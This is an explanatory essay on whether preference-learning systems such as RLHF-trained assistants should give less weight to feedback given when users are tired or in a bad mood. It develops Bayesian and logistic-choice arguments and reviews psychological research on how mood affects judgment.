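# Should feedback given in a bad mood or when tired count for less?

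## Reactions, moods and preferences

Software often has to infer what people want from how they react to it. A music service treats a skipped song as a sign of dislike. Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the chatbot on the replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such training tries to model human preferences and also uses them as data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this idea a general principle for building AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he says that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. But people behave differently when they are irritable, sad or exhausted, and may then reject things they would welcome on another day. Should a system that learns from people's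 reactions give less weight to reactions from such times?

Suppose a digital assistant starts proposing a plan each evening for the next day, covering when to get up, which tasks to do in what order, and when to leave for appointments. On most evenings the user reads the plan, changes a thing or two and accepts it. After hard days, the user dismisses it. After a month the assistant has a record of perhaps ten dismissals, nearly all after hard days, and has to estimate from that record whether the user wants the plans.

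At least four explanations fit. The user may have rejected the plan carelessly, and would have done the same whether it was good or terrible. Or the user may have been in a sour mood and would have rejected anything that evening, even a favourite song. The user may also really not want to plan when tired. Thinking about tomorrow takes effort, and someone can sensibly want to leave it until morning while still liking the plans on other evenings. Or the plans themselves may be irritating. Unfinished tasks roll over after a hard day, so the assistant produces its longest and most crowded plans on the evenings when the user has the least patience for them.

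The right response depends on the explanation. If the user was careless or in a bad mood, the assistant should change very little. If the user dislikes planning when tired, the assistant should wait until the morning to show the plan after a hard day. If the plans are too crowded, it should make them shorter. The timing of the dismissals does not show which explanation is right, because all four predict dismissals after hard days, and more than one may be true of the same evening.

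### Terms

A *reaction* is any response that a system treats as evidence of what a person wants, such as a rating, a choice between two outputs, a complaint or a dismissal. A *preference* is what the person favours, which the system has to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers one thing to another. A dismissal supplies only one side of that comparison. A user who turns down a plan now might prefer no plan at all, a shorter plan or the same plan at breakfast.

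The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends a more demanding notion of preference for economics, on which preferences are *total* evaluations that cover everything the person considers relevant. If the user counts tiredness as a reason to leave tomorrow alone, their evaluation already includes that reason, and it would be odd to correct for it afterwards.

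Some economists hold that a preference is just a pattern of choices. Paul Samuelson suggested in 1938 that economists define preferences through choice and drop all mention of mental states. On a strict reading of that view, the ten dismissals are part of the pattern, and there is no attitude behind them for a bad mood to distort. Discounting them fits better with the rival view that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a choice may not match a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view mentalist. Hausman takes the mentalist side and calls the theory of revealed preference untenable, though Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma have challenged parts of his account.

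Preferences may also change from one state to the next. Lambert points out that the mathematics of reinforcement learning was developed for fixed rewards, whereas human preferences drift constantly and may shift even while one person labels a long run of examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it plausible to treat the effects of bodily changes on behaviour as "visceral preferences" and count them like any other preferences. Its examples are blood sugar, hormones and age, but tiredness seems to belong on the list too. A *state-dependent preference* is a real preference of this kind that differs between states. For example, the same person may want quiet when tired and conversation when rested, without being mistaken either time.

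*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) uses *affect* as the general term for a felt quality of goodness or badness. A *mood* is a mild and fairly stable form of affect that need not be about anything. It typically lasts hours or days, according to *Mood*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the Union of International Associations (UIA). An *emotion* is more intense and has an object, such as anger at a colleague or fear of a dog. An emotion can also fade into a mood. The user who was furious with a colleague at four o'clock may feel only out of sorts by nine, and may no longer connect the feeling with the colleague.

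*Fatigue* is tiredness from sustained effort or lack of rest, and it may make a person less willing to think a judgment through. It often accompanies a bad mood, but people can also be worn out and content, as after a day in the mountains. The two might also affect a reaction differently. A bad mood would bias the user's judgment of the plan, while fatigue might mean that the user hardly judged the plan at all.

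*Incidental affect* is a feeling that comes from something other than what a person is judging, and *integral affect* is a feeling that comes from the thing being judged. Västfjäll and colleagues give the example of someone walking in a sunny park, eating ice cream, when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving child and asks for a donation. The good mood from the weather is incidental to the decision about giving, and the feeling the photograph stirs is integral. In the case of the evening plan, gloom left over from a bad meeting is incidental, and annoyance at a plan that starts at six in the morning is integral.

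The distinction sorts feelings by their source, but annoyance from the meeting and annoyance from the plan may feel exactly alike to the user. Västfjäll and colleagues expect the two kinds of affect to occur together regularly, because people are always in some affective state and most things they judge stir some feeling. The user therefore always reacts in some mood, so any discount has to compare one state with another.

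Integral affect can also mislead. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes a person who is afraid to fly and drives instead, although driving the same distance carries a higher risk of death. Incidental affect, such as a bad mood with an outside cause, might in turn help the user notice a real fault in the plan that a more cheerful reader would have missed, such as two appointments with no time to travel between them.

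### The proposal to discount

The proposal is that when a system has evidence that a person was tired or in a bad mood, it should *discount* their reaction, meaning that it should adjust its estimate of their preference less than it would for the same reaction on an ordinary day. The discount may be slight, or it may be total, in which case the reaction leaves the estimate unchanged.

A system can act immediately on feedback given in a bad mood or when tired, but give it less weight in what it learns. If a tired user dismisses a plan, the assistant can remove it at once and still treat the dismissal as weak evidence about whether to offer another one tomorrow. Similarly, when a friend says "leave me alone" at the end of a terrible day, a person can leave and call again in the morning.

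The proposal usually covers only bad moods and tiredness, but its reasoning seems to apply to good moods too. If gloom from a meeting makes a rejection less informative, cheerfulness from good news should make an acceptance less informative. A rule that gives less weight to rejections made in a bad mood but full weight to acceptances made in a good one would bias the estimate towards the conclusion that people like what the system offers.

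One argument for discounting such feedback is that people already discount their own words in this way. They apologise for things they said when exhausted and ask others not to hold the words against them. A friend who gave everything said late at night the same weight as what the speaker said after a night's sleep would get a poor picture of the speaker. An assistant that weighed all reactions equally could make the same mistake and might withdraw a feature the user values because of reactions on a few bad evenings. Users may not make the correction themselves at the time, since according to Lerner and colleagues people are typically unaware that a feeling has carried over from one situation to another.

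However, the apologies are weaker evidence than they seem, because many are only for how a remark was made. Someone who says "I'm sorry I snapped at you about the dishes" may still think the dishes were dirty. A listener who treats every such apology as a retraction will discount many complaints that the speaker would repeat, more politely, the next day.

One reason not to discount such feedback is that people are sometimes told they are "just tired" when they are right. Abby Medcalf, who writes for a popular audience, includes "You're just tired, that's why you're acting like this" in a list on her website of everyday remarks that teach people to distrust their own perceptions. Philosophers have examined the pattern more closely in the case of anger. Shiloh Whitney's *Anger Gaslighting and Affective Injustice* takes from Marilyn Frye the idea that anger needs *uptake*, which means that others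 have to let it turn their attention to what the person is angry about. When they refuse, they focus on the person's emotional state instead and try to calm the person down. Campbell's *Being Dismissed* (1994) makes a related point about words such as "bitter" and "emotional", which describe people in a way that excuses others from taking them seriously.

This argument applies only partly to the evening plans. Whitney writes about moral anger, which presents something as a wrong, and she distinguishes it from the mere irritation of a person who stubs a toe and swears. Waving away a plan is usually closer to irritation. She also grants that anger can be miscalibrated, so her account doesn't require others to accept every angry claim as true. Her point about the shift of attention still applies, though. If the user waves the plan away and the assistant first infers something about the user's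 mood, the assistant hasn't examined the plan, and one of the four explanations was that the plan is bad.

People who apologize for what they said when tired are discounting their own words, usually after a rest, and they know better than anyone what lay behind them. With "you're just tired", the listener does the discounting, often while the speaker still means what they said. *Tone Policing and the Assertion of Authority* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes people who object to a speaker's tone as claiming authority over the conversation, because they decide both that it needs an intervention and what standard to judge it by. A system that discounts reactions by its own estimate of the user's mood is in the listener's place. It also made the plans the user is complaining about, so discounting the complaints risks protecting its existing assumptions.

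### Three separate questions

A remark such as "she was tired, so it doesn't count" slides over three questions:

1. Did the person's state alter the reaction?
2. If it did, does the altered reaction have less authority as an expression of what the person wants?
3. Can the system tell?

A bad mood or tiredness changed a user's reaction only if the same user would have responded differently to the same plan after an easy day. Knowing that the user was tired is not enough to establish this, because a tired person may reject a bad plan for the same reason a rested person would. Psychology can show how much moods and fatigue usually change people's judgments, but not how they affected a particular reaction.

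Measuring a user's judgment on good and bad days cannot by itself settle how much authority their reactions have. A user who does not want to plan when tired may dismiss a plan because of the tiredness, but the dismissal still accurately expresses what they want on such an evening. Another user may have disliked the plans from the start and accepted them out of politeness or habit. When a hard day removes the politeness, their reaction changes and becomes more candid. Judging that a reaction has less authority therefore requires a view about which of a person's states represents them, and on which subjects.

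Even if the user dismissed the plan because of a bad mood and would disown the dismissal by morning, the assistant still has to find this out from what it can observe. It may see a calendar full of meetings, a late hour and a curt reply, which fit a miserable user but also a cheerful one who is late for dinner. The assistant also needs to know what caused the mood, because the case for discounting the dismissal depends on the mood having come from something other than the plan.

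Discounting such feedback requires an answer to all three questions. If the user's state made no difference to the reaction, a discount throws away good evidence. If it made a difference but the reaction still has authority, a discount overrides the person. If the system cannot tell which evenings were affected, it will discount the wrong ones, perhaps as often as the right ones. Of the four explanations of the dismissals, only carelessness and general sourness clearly support a discount. If the user prefers not to plan when tired, the system should estimate preferences separately for hard and easy days, and if the plans themselves were irritating, it should count the dismissal in full. Even where a discount is right, its size should depend on how much more probable a dismissal is from a user who dislikes the plans than from one who likes them (the likelihood ratio), and on how closely the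 user's choices follow their preferences in that state (β in models of choice).

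## What discounting a reaction does to an inference

Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to like or dislike the evening plans, and then the user dismisses one. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds that the user dislikes the plans are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If a user who dislikes the plans dismisses one with probability 0.8 and a user who likes them does so with probability 0.2, the ratio is 4. The odds go from even to 4 to 1, so the probability that the user dislikes the plans rises from 50% to 80%.

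A discount moves the ratio towards 1. With a ratio of 1.5, the same dismissal raises the probability to only 60%, and with a ratio of 1 it changes nothing. Ignoring a dismissal completely is therefore right only if a user who likes the plans was as likely to dismiss this one as a user who dislikes them.

Discounted reactions can still add up to strong evidence, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten dismissals with a ratio of 1.5 each move even odds to about 58 to 1. This assumes that the dismissals are independent given the user's preference. If one quarrel put the user in a bad mood for a week, that week's dismissals share a cause, and together they count for less than the product of their ratios.

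### The logistic model and β

Most research on learning preferences gets these probabilities from a formula called the logistic choice model. Each option has a *reward* r, a number for how much the person wants it, and the probability that the person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the rewards are equal, the person picks each option with probability 0.5. If they differ, the rationality parameter β determines how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at very high values they almost never pick the worse one. When A's reward is higher by 1, the person picks A with probability 0.88 if β = 2 and 0.62 if β = 0.5.

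The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a choice of A supports the hypothesis that the person prefers A by 1 over the hypothesis that they prefer B by 1. The ratio is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, at β = 2, and 0.62/0.38, or about 1.65, at β = 0.5. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 2 and 0.5, so a choice at the lower β provides a quarter as much evidence in log-odds. The assistant would need four such choices, all for A, to learn as much as it would from one choice at β = 2.

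Some researchers instead use a temperature, the inverse of β. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference in reward, so that someone who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. If fatigue works like this, a tired person chooses as though the options were closer in reward than they are.

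The formula is easy to work with but not very realistic. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, whose title uses another term for the logistic model, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that such models treat people as noisy but unbiased. They add that most models of people stay fixed throughout an interaction, although a user's energy and motivation may change. They call for personal, contextual and dynamic models, but they offer research questions and no experiments, and they grant that researchers use simple models mainly because these make learning tractable. Lowering β when a user is tired would address the objection that models are fixed but not the one about bias, since a lower β only makes the modeled choices more random.

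### Lowering β and lowering the weight

A system can discount a choice by using a lower β in the formula, or by keeping the formula unchanged and multiplying the choice's contribution by a weight below 1. During training, a system adjusts its reward estimates to minimise a *loss*, a penalty for making the observed choices improbable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a loss that multiplies each comparison's penalty by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two answers are in quality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β with the expected reliability of each choice, and describes this as a way of reweighting observations.

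The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a user makes 100 choices between a short plan and a long one, all while tired, and picks the short one 88 times. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward gap is 2. If the system gives each choice a weight of a quarter, the best-fitting gap is still 2, but the system is less sure of it, as if it had seen 22 short plans in 25 choices. If the system instead sets β to a quarter, the best-fitting gap is 8, because someone who chooses that erratically would pick the short plan 88% of the time only if they liked it much more.

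When the estimated gap is 0, one more choice of the short plan pushes the estimate up equally under both methods. When the gap is 4, the push is about fifteen times as strong under the low-β method. At that gap, the ordinary formula already makes the choice 98% probable, so seeing it again adds little, but with β = 0.25 the choice is only 73% probable.

A discount through β can therefore lead the system to infer a stronger preference from a consistent record. That inference is correct if tired choices are that noisy. If the user chooses as steadily when tired as when rested, the system exaggerates the preference fourfold. A low weight can't cause this mistake, but it slows the system's learning from good evidence.

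We can infer only the product of β and the reward gap from choices. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate the reliability of people who compare items for pay. They point out that multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing every β by it leaves all the predictions unchanged, so they fix the scale of the rewards to compare raters. An assistant with only one user could fix the scale with reactions from ordinary days, then estimate how noisy the reactions on bad days are by comparison.

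This comparison matters more than the absolute value of β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a system with the wrong value for a single constant β can still rank courses of action correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) contrasts this with errors about how much a person values later rewards, which remove the guarantee of an accurate result even when they are slight. But a system that discounts feedback given in a bad mood uses at least two values of β, and if it gets the relation between them wrong, it can give some evenings too much influence.

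A system also needs a reason for its choice of β that is independent of the reaction it is discounting. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if β can take any value for each comparison, the data fit any set of rewards that ranks each compared pair in the order most choices favour. If each comparison can also have its own shift for or against an option, the data fit any rewards at all. An assistant that decided how far to discount each dismissal after seeing it could keep any opinion of its plans. β can also be negative, which describes a person who tends to choose what they like less. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows that reversing the sign of both the rewards and the trust parameter leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so a record of dismissals could count as evidence that the user loves the plans. The assistant could avoid some of these problems by setting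 β from the time of day or the user's own report of a bad day, although behaviour alone can't in general separate preferences from biases.

### Three models of a reaction in a bad mood

Lowering β treats a bad mood as noise, but a mood could also push reactions in one direction, or the user could want something different on a bad day. The evening plans example shows how much the choice between these models matters. Suppose a rested user rejects a plan with probability 0.8 if they dislike the plans and 0.2 if they like them. The table shows how these probabilities might change on a hard evening. The figures are invented for illustration.

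| Model of the evening | Rejects if they dislike the plans | Rejects if they like the plans | Ratio of a rejection, in favour of disliking | Ratio of an acceptance, in favour of liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Noise | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Negative shift | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 10 |

*Noise* pulls both probabilities towards 0.5. In the logistic model, the figures in the table correspond to a fall in β to about three-tenths of its rested value. Rejections and acceptances lose the same share of their evidence, so both should be discounted. Under noise, a user who dislikes the plans should also accept them more often after a hard day, with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, because some of the rejections they meant to make become acceptances.

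A *negative shift* lowers the appeal of whatever the assistant offers, so the user is more likely to reject a plan whether or not they like it. In the logistic model, the shift adds a constant to the log-odds of a rejection. Shejole and colleagues describe an existing model with a similar term, in which each evaluator can have a bias for or against a whole group of items. The system should correct for the shift by estimating how often this user would reject a plan they like on such an evening, then comparing what happened with that estimate.

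A user with a *state-dependent preference* may like the plans in one state and not in another. A dismissal after a hard day may have the full ratio of 4 as evidence about hard evenings and a ratio close to 1 as evidence about easy ones. The right treatment is to learn what the user wants in each state.

Each model matches one explanation for the dismissals. The noise model fits carelessness, the shift model fits general sourness, and the state-dependent preference model fits not wanting to plan when tired. The explanation that the plans were crowded needs no model of mood, because a crowded plan is a different option with a lower reward.

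If the assistant treats a preference that depends on the user's state as noise, it can become very confident in a false conclusion. Suppose that over a month the user accepts the assistant's plans on twenty easy evenings and dismisses them on ten hard ones. Under the noise model, the ten dismissals alone give odds of 58 to 1 that the user dislikes the plans, but the twenty acceptances outweigh them by a factor of billions. The assistant concludes that the user likes the plans and keeps offering them on hard evenings, even though the user has always dismissed them then.

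Noise is a poor explanation of that month. However tired people are, pure noise can't raise their chance of rejecting something they like above one half, so ten rejections in a row would have a probability below one in a thousand. A strong enough negative shift or a state-dependent preference would explain the run, but they predict different reactions to other things. A user in a generally sour mood should also be harder to please with music or a joke, while a user who only wants to avoid planning may be happy with both.

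### Why praise in a bad mood can count for more

Under the negative shift in the table, a rejection has a ratio of 1.9, less than half its rested value. An acceptance has a ratio of 10, because a user who likes the plans still accepts half of them and a user who dislikes them accepts only one in twenty. Starting from even odds, a single acceptance raises the probability that the user likes the plans to 91%, compared with 80% on a rested evening. Praise given in a bad mood can therefore deserve more weight than usual, and a rule that discounts everything a user does in a bad mood would discount the strongest evidence from that evening.

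The table also shows that a shift moves evidence from one reaction to the other, while noise destroys most of it. The product of the two ratios is 16 for a rested user, 19 under the shift, and 2.25 under noise. Before it knows how the user will react, an assistant that starts from even odds can expect to learn about three-quarters as much from an evening under the shift as from a rested evening, and about a tenth as much from an evening under noise.

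Fatigue might produce a mixture of the two. Say a tired user dismisses half of the plans without reading them and judges the rest as usual. The probability of a rejection is then 0.9 if they dislike the plans and 0.6 if they like them, a ratio of 1.5, the same as under noise. But the user never accepts a plan without reading it, so an acceptance keeps its full ratio of 4. Shejole and colleagues review a related model in which raters sometimes follow the quality of the items and sometimes follow irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. An assistant may need to discount whichever response takes the least effort. If accepting took one tap and dismissing took three, a tired user might accept plans carelessly, and the assistant would need to discount acceptances instead.

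For cheerful users the pattern reverses, so a complaint from someone in a very good mood is unusually strong evidence against a plan.

A shift also matters less when the user compares two plans. If a bad mood lowers the appeal of both by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the probability of choosing either. Asking an irritable user to pick the longer or the shorter plan could therefore give better evidence than asking whether they like the plan, but only if the mood doesn't lower the longer plan's appeal more than the shorter one's.

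### What the wrong model costs

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when a system assumes the wrong β. They simulated people teaching a robot which coloured squares to prefer on a grid by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping the robot partway. Earlier researchers had usually given all such feedback the same β, often 1, but Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate β to each type. They had the simulated teachers give five pieces of feedback for each of four known goals and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The robot then used that β to infer an unknown goal from five more pieces of feedback.

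When the feedback was very noisy, the robot did much better with the fitted β than with β = 1, and about as well as with the true value. Assuming too low a β did little harm, but assuming too high a β made the inferred goals much worse, because the robot treated mistakes as strong evidence of what the person wanted. Suppose accepting a plan has a reward 1 higher than dismissing it, but the user dismisses it by accident. The probability of such a slip is 0.38 with β = 0.5 but less than 0.01 with β = 5, so a system that assumes β = 5 treats the dismissal as almost conclusive evidence that the user doesn't like the plan. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake like this, the likelihood of the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

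They also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and made easy comparisons between routes. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from the comparisons, which people got almost entirely right. The same person can therefore need a different β for different kinds of feedback. If fatigue lowers β, the drop might be larger for demanding feedback, such as rewriting a plan, than for choosing between two plans.

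Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. Their argument that a low value is safe assumes a robot with no initial opinion about the goal, which limits its support for generous discounts on bad-mood feedback. An assistant that already believes its plans are popular would keep that belief if it set β too low for every complaint. Ghosal and colleagues also fitted β using goals they had given people. They did not ask people to pursue a known goal while irritable or exhausted, which researchers would have to do to fit β for moods.

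Fitting β can help even when people are biased in a consistent direction. In further simulations, it improved inferences about people who were short-sighted or focused mostly on the most intense part of an experience. It did not help with a bias that made people overestimate or underestimate the chance of good outcomes, so it might not be enough if a bad mood makes people expect things to go badly.

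Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show why the right model of a bias can be so valuable. They simulated eight kinds of departure from rational planning and gave an observer the correct model of each. In seven of the eight, the observer learned more about a person's goals from some degree of irrationality than from rational behaviour. In one driving scenario, drivers who planned well ahead merged into the next lane however much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching them. Short-sighted drivers merged if they cared little about speed and tried to overtake if they cared a lot. The observer gained 0.696 units of information from the most short-sighted drivers and 0.004 from the most far-sighted, out of a possible 1.39.

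*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) points out that even random mistakes can help an observer, because they can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option over another. Someone who never makes mistakes picks the better option whether it is slightly or vastly better, while a noisier person picks the worse option often when the two are close in value and rarely when they are far apart. The observer has to know β to use this, and noise is an advantage only for some starting beliefs.

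The most important result for discounting comes from Chan and colleagues, who found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial estimate. The evening plans show a mild version of this problem. Suppose the user likes the plans, a bad mood shifts their reactions as in the table, and they accept five plans and reject five over ten hard evenings. Under the noise model, the acceptances and rejections cancel out and the assistant learns nothing, although the correct model would give odds of about 4,000 to 1 that the user likes the plans. With a stronger shift, the user would reject most of the plans despite liking them. The noise model would then lead the assistant to conclude that the user dislikes the plans, and discounting the reactions would only make it reach that conclusion more slowly.

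When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisy, they used a fixed β of 10, which is fairly high, at least for their small artificial environments. Some of the damage may therefore have come from overconfidence, which a lower β would have reduced. They also found that an observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than one who assumed noise. This suggests that, for an assistant, recognising that a mood pushes reactions downwards may matter more than measuring exactly how far. All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers had built in the bias and so knew what it was.

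### Learning what people want in each state

In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues built a system for preferences that change with mood. They describe a driver who has one *reward function* (a rule that scores each way of driving) when calm and another when impatient. If another car cuts in, the driver may become impatient and care more about speed and less about keeping a distance. A system that assumes a single reward function would treat the change as noise.

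Their system estimates both reward functions and how events move a person from one to the other. It first shows the user a driving scene to set the mood, then asks which of two continuations they prefer, and then asks again from wherever the chosen continuation ended. Because the probability of each mood depends on what happened in the previous scene, the system has evidence about the user's mood before they choose and doesn't have to infer it from the choice itself. In simulations with two moods, the system recovered both reward functions and learned the one for the more frequent mood faster.

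An assistant would have the same trouble with rare moods, because it might see only a few hard evenings a month. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, suggest a way to learn from fewer examples. They argue that a change in context often leaves the underlying preference unchanged but alters how much some feature matters. Someone who wants a robot to be safe cares about its distance from the stove only when the stove is hot. In simulations, a system that learned these effects separately needed a tenth as many answers about preferences to reach the same accuracy as the methods it was compared with. A user might likewise dislike crowded plans in every mood but mind them much more when tired. The assistant could then use what it learned on easy evenings and learn only how much more crowding matters on hard ones.

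The system with two moods did less well when Basu and colleagues tested it on ten real people. For each person, it learned two nearly identical reward functions, whose average scores differed by only 6% to 12%. The participants' ratings of the driving did not depend significantly on mood either. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for preferences to differ, and that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry.

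## Whether mood changes how people evaluate things

Psychologists can change moods more effectively with methods such as sad music and memories of painful events than with a driving simulator. Since the 1980s, they have used these methods to test whether people in a bad mood judge things more harshly. If they do, a negative shift is a sensible way to model the user's feedback on bad evenings; otherwise, a bad mood gives the assistant little reason to discount a dismissal.

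### How a feeling gets into a judgment

According to the *feelings-as-information* account, people often evaluate something by asking themselves how they feel about it and treating whatever feeling they notice as the answer. Someone asked how satisfied they are with their life may do this instead of considering their health, work and friendships one by one. Västfjäll and colleagues explain that this leads to errors because people can't easily tell a reaction to what they are judging from a feeling they already had. In studies they review, people reported greater well-being after finding a coin in a copying machine or learning that their football team had won.

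The account also predicts that people will stop relying on a feeling once they notice its cause is irrelevant. Someone who thinks "I'm gloomy because it has rained all week" has no reason to treat the gloom as information about their life.

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, tested whether mood changes how people judge their lives and whether drawing attention to the mood's cause removes the effect. In their first experiment, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then rated their satisfaction with life, in what looked like a separate task. Those who had described happy events gave much higher ratings. In the second experiment, a research assistant telephoned 84 people, either on the first sunny spring days after a long grey spell or on rainy days. At the start of each call, she either did not mention the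 weather, mentioned it in passing, or said that the study was about it. People were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, but only if she had not mentioned the weather. Drawing attention to the cause of the mood also removed the effect in the first experiment.

If the account is right, the strongest moods do not necessarily distort judgments the most. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that people usually know what caused an intense emotion, so they are less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else. The milder mood that follows is more likely to affect unrelated judgments. A user who was furious with a colleague at four o'clock might judge a plan fairly at half past four and unfairly at nine. In that case, a system that discounted reactions in proportion to visible anger would discount the fair judgment more than the unfair one.

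Noticing the cause of a mood does not always stop it from affecting judgment. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a study in which anxious people, and people who pay little attention to their feelings, still relied on their mood after being reminded of its cause. Particular emotions can also bias judgment in different ways. For example, fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they affect people's estimates of risk differently.

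Mood might also affect judgments through memory. *The temperature effect on perceived income* suggests that hot weather could make people pessimistic about their income because a bad mood brings unpleasant experiences to mind. A user in a bad mood might remember the three plans that went wrong and forget the ten that worked. Knowing what caused the mood would not necessarily help the user remember those ten.

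### What larger studies found

Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports that the early experiments on mood and life satisfaction were small, with an average of 11 people in each condition. Their effects were typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average.

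Lucas thinks these effects are too large to be plausible. A sad memory is supposed to lower life satisfaction by lowering mood. If it lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each such fall in mood lowers satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, the memory should lower satisfaction by only 0.3. But the reported effects on satisfaction were at least as large as the effects such procedures usually have on mood. The weather experiment has the same problem. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn notes that it found a 1.7-point gap in life satisfaction between sunny and rainy days, on a ten-point scale. Other research puts the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse at about 1.5 points.

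In 2017 Yap, Lucas and colleagues published nine replications with samples of 118 to 401 people, just over 2,000 in all. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction. The pooled effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average in the original studies. With an effect that size, a random person from the happier group reports more satisfaction than a random person from the sadder group about 54% of the time. With an effect of 1.5 standard deviations, the figure would be about 86%.

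Surveys have not supported the weather result either. Lucas and Lawless compared the life satisfaction of almost one million Americans with the weather at the time and found no systematic effect. Simonsohn cites an Australian study with 90,000 observations in which the effect was close to zero. Two findings count against the possible objection that ordinary weather affects mood less than the first sun after weeks of cloud. Lucas and Lawless found no larger effect when the weather was unseasonable or had changed suddenly, and Simonsohn points out that the 1983 difference came from unusually low satisfaction on the rainy days, which fell several days into a wet spell.

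Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found a statistically significant effect in two large Canadian health surveys, especially among women and people in poor health. The effect could still be very small, since large surveys can detect differences too small to matter in practice.

Norbert Schwarz objected that his study with Clore was about misattributed moods and that the surveys did not measure mood. The objection is reasonable because weather may be a poor way of changing people's moods. *Temperature influences mood* reviews conflicting evidence. Some studies found no link between weather and mood, while diary studies found that people felt worse on cloudy or rainy days. The nine replications are better evidence because they were designed to test mood itself.

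A study by Eid and Diener is closer to the assistant's situation because it followed the same people over time. Lucas reports that their moods varied considerably over three months but their life satisfaction did not, and that the small changes in satisfaction were only weakly related to changes in mood.

For comparison with these results, the illustrative negative shift used earlier, which raised the probability that a user who likes the plans rejects one from 0.2 to 0.5, is roughly 0.8 standard deviations in the logistic model. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations would raise that probability only to about 0.25, and would raise the probability of a rejection from a user who dislikes the plans from 0.8 to 0.84. The likelihood ratio of a rejection would fall from 4 to 3.4. An assistant that started from even odds would then be 77% confident after a rejection that the user dislikes the plans,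 instead of 80%.

This conversion is rough, partly because the 0.15 is measured against the variation in answers across people, and one person's answers vary less. In the Australian data, lasting differences between people explained about half the variation. If the same is true here, the shift for a single user is about 0.21 and the ratio is 3.2, which would still justify only a slight discount.

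### Moods and questions about work and health

Askim and Knardahl (2021), in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, studied other kinds of judgment. They used pictures and music to put 67 employees in good, neutral and bad moods, in random order, during a two-hour session. In each mood, the participants answered 41 questions by clicking on an unmarked line, which made it hard to repeat an earlier answer from memory. Between moods, they did memory exercises meant to clear the previous mood.

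The method clearly changed how people felt. Their average rating on a 19-point scale of pleasantness was 12.3 in the neutral condition and 7.4 in the bad mood. But their answers to the other questions hardly changed. They rated their general health at 80.4 out of 100 in the good and neutral moods and 80.2 in the bad one. Their sensitivity to painful heat did not change either.

Four of the 20 questions about work, health and personality were possible exceptions:

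- In a good mood, people were less likely to say that they had too much to do (54 against 58 in the neutral mood).
- They also agreed more strongly that they tend to think the best of people.
- In a bad mood, they reported slightly less support from co-workers (81 against 83).
- They were also slightly more satisfied with their opportunities for personal growth (71 against 69).

None of these differences remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Askim and Knardahl ran 48 tests, and chance alone should produce two or three apparent effects at the usual threshold. They still suspect that mood affects answers to evaluative questions and questions about other people more than answers to neutral questions, such as how often work piles up. "Did you like this plan?" is an evaluative question, so the assistant can't fully rely on the results for neutral ones.

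### When a bad mood makes things look better

The increase in satisfaction with personal growth may have been chance, but other studies have also found judgments moving in the opposite direction to the mood. In 1987 Schwarz, Strack and colleagues had people answer questions in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. People in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives as a whole but less satisfied with their housing, presumably because their homes looked shabby by comparison. This is a *contrast effect*, in which people judge something against whatever else they have in mind, so a pleasant setting can make it look worse and an unpleasant one can make it look better. For example, a dull plan for tomorrow might look attractive after a terrible afternoon. Västfjäll and colleagues also discuss contrast effects with film clips, where the feeling left by one clip shifts reactions to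 the next in the opposite direction.

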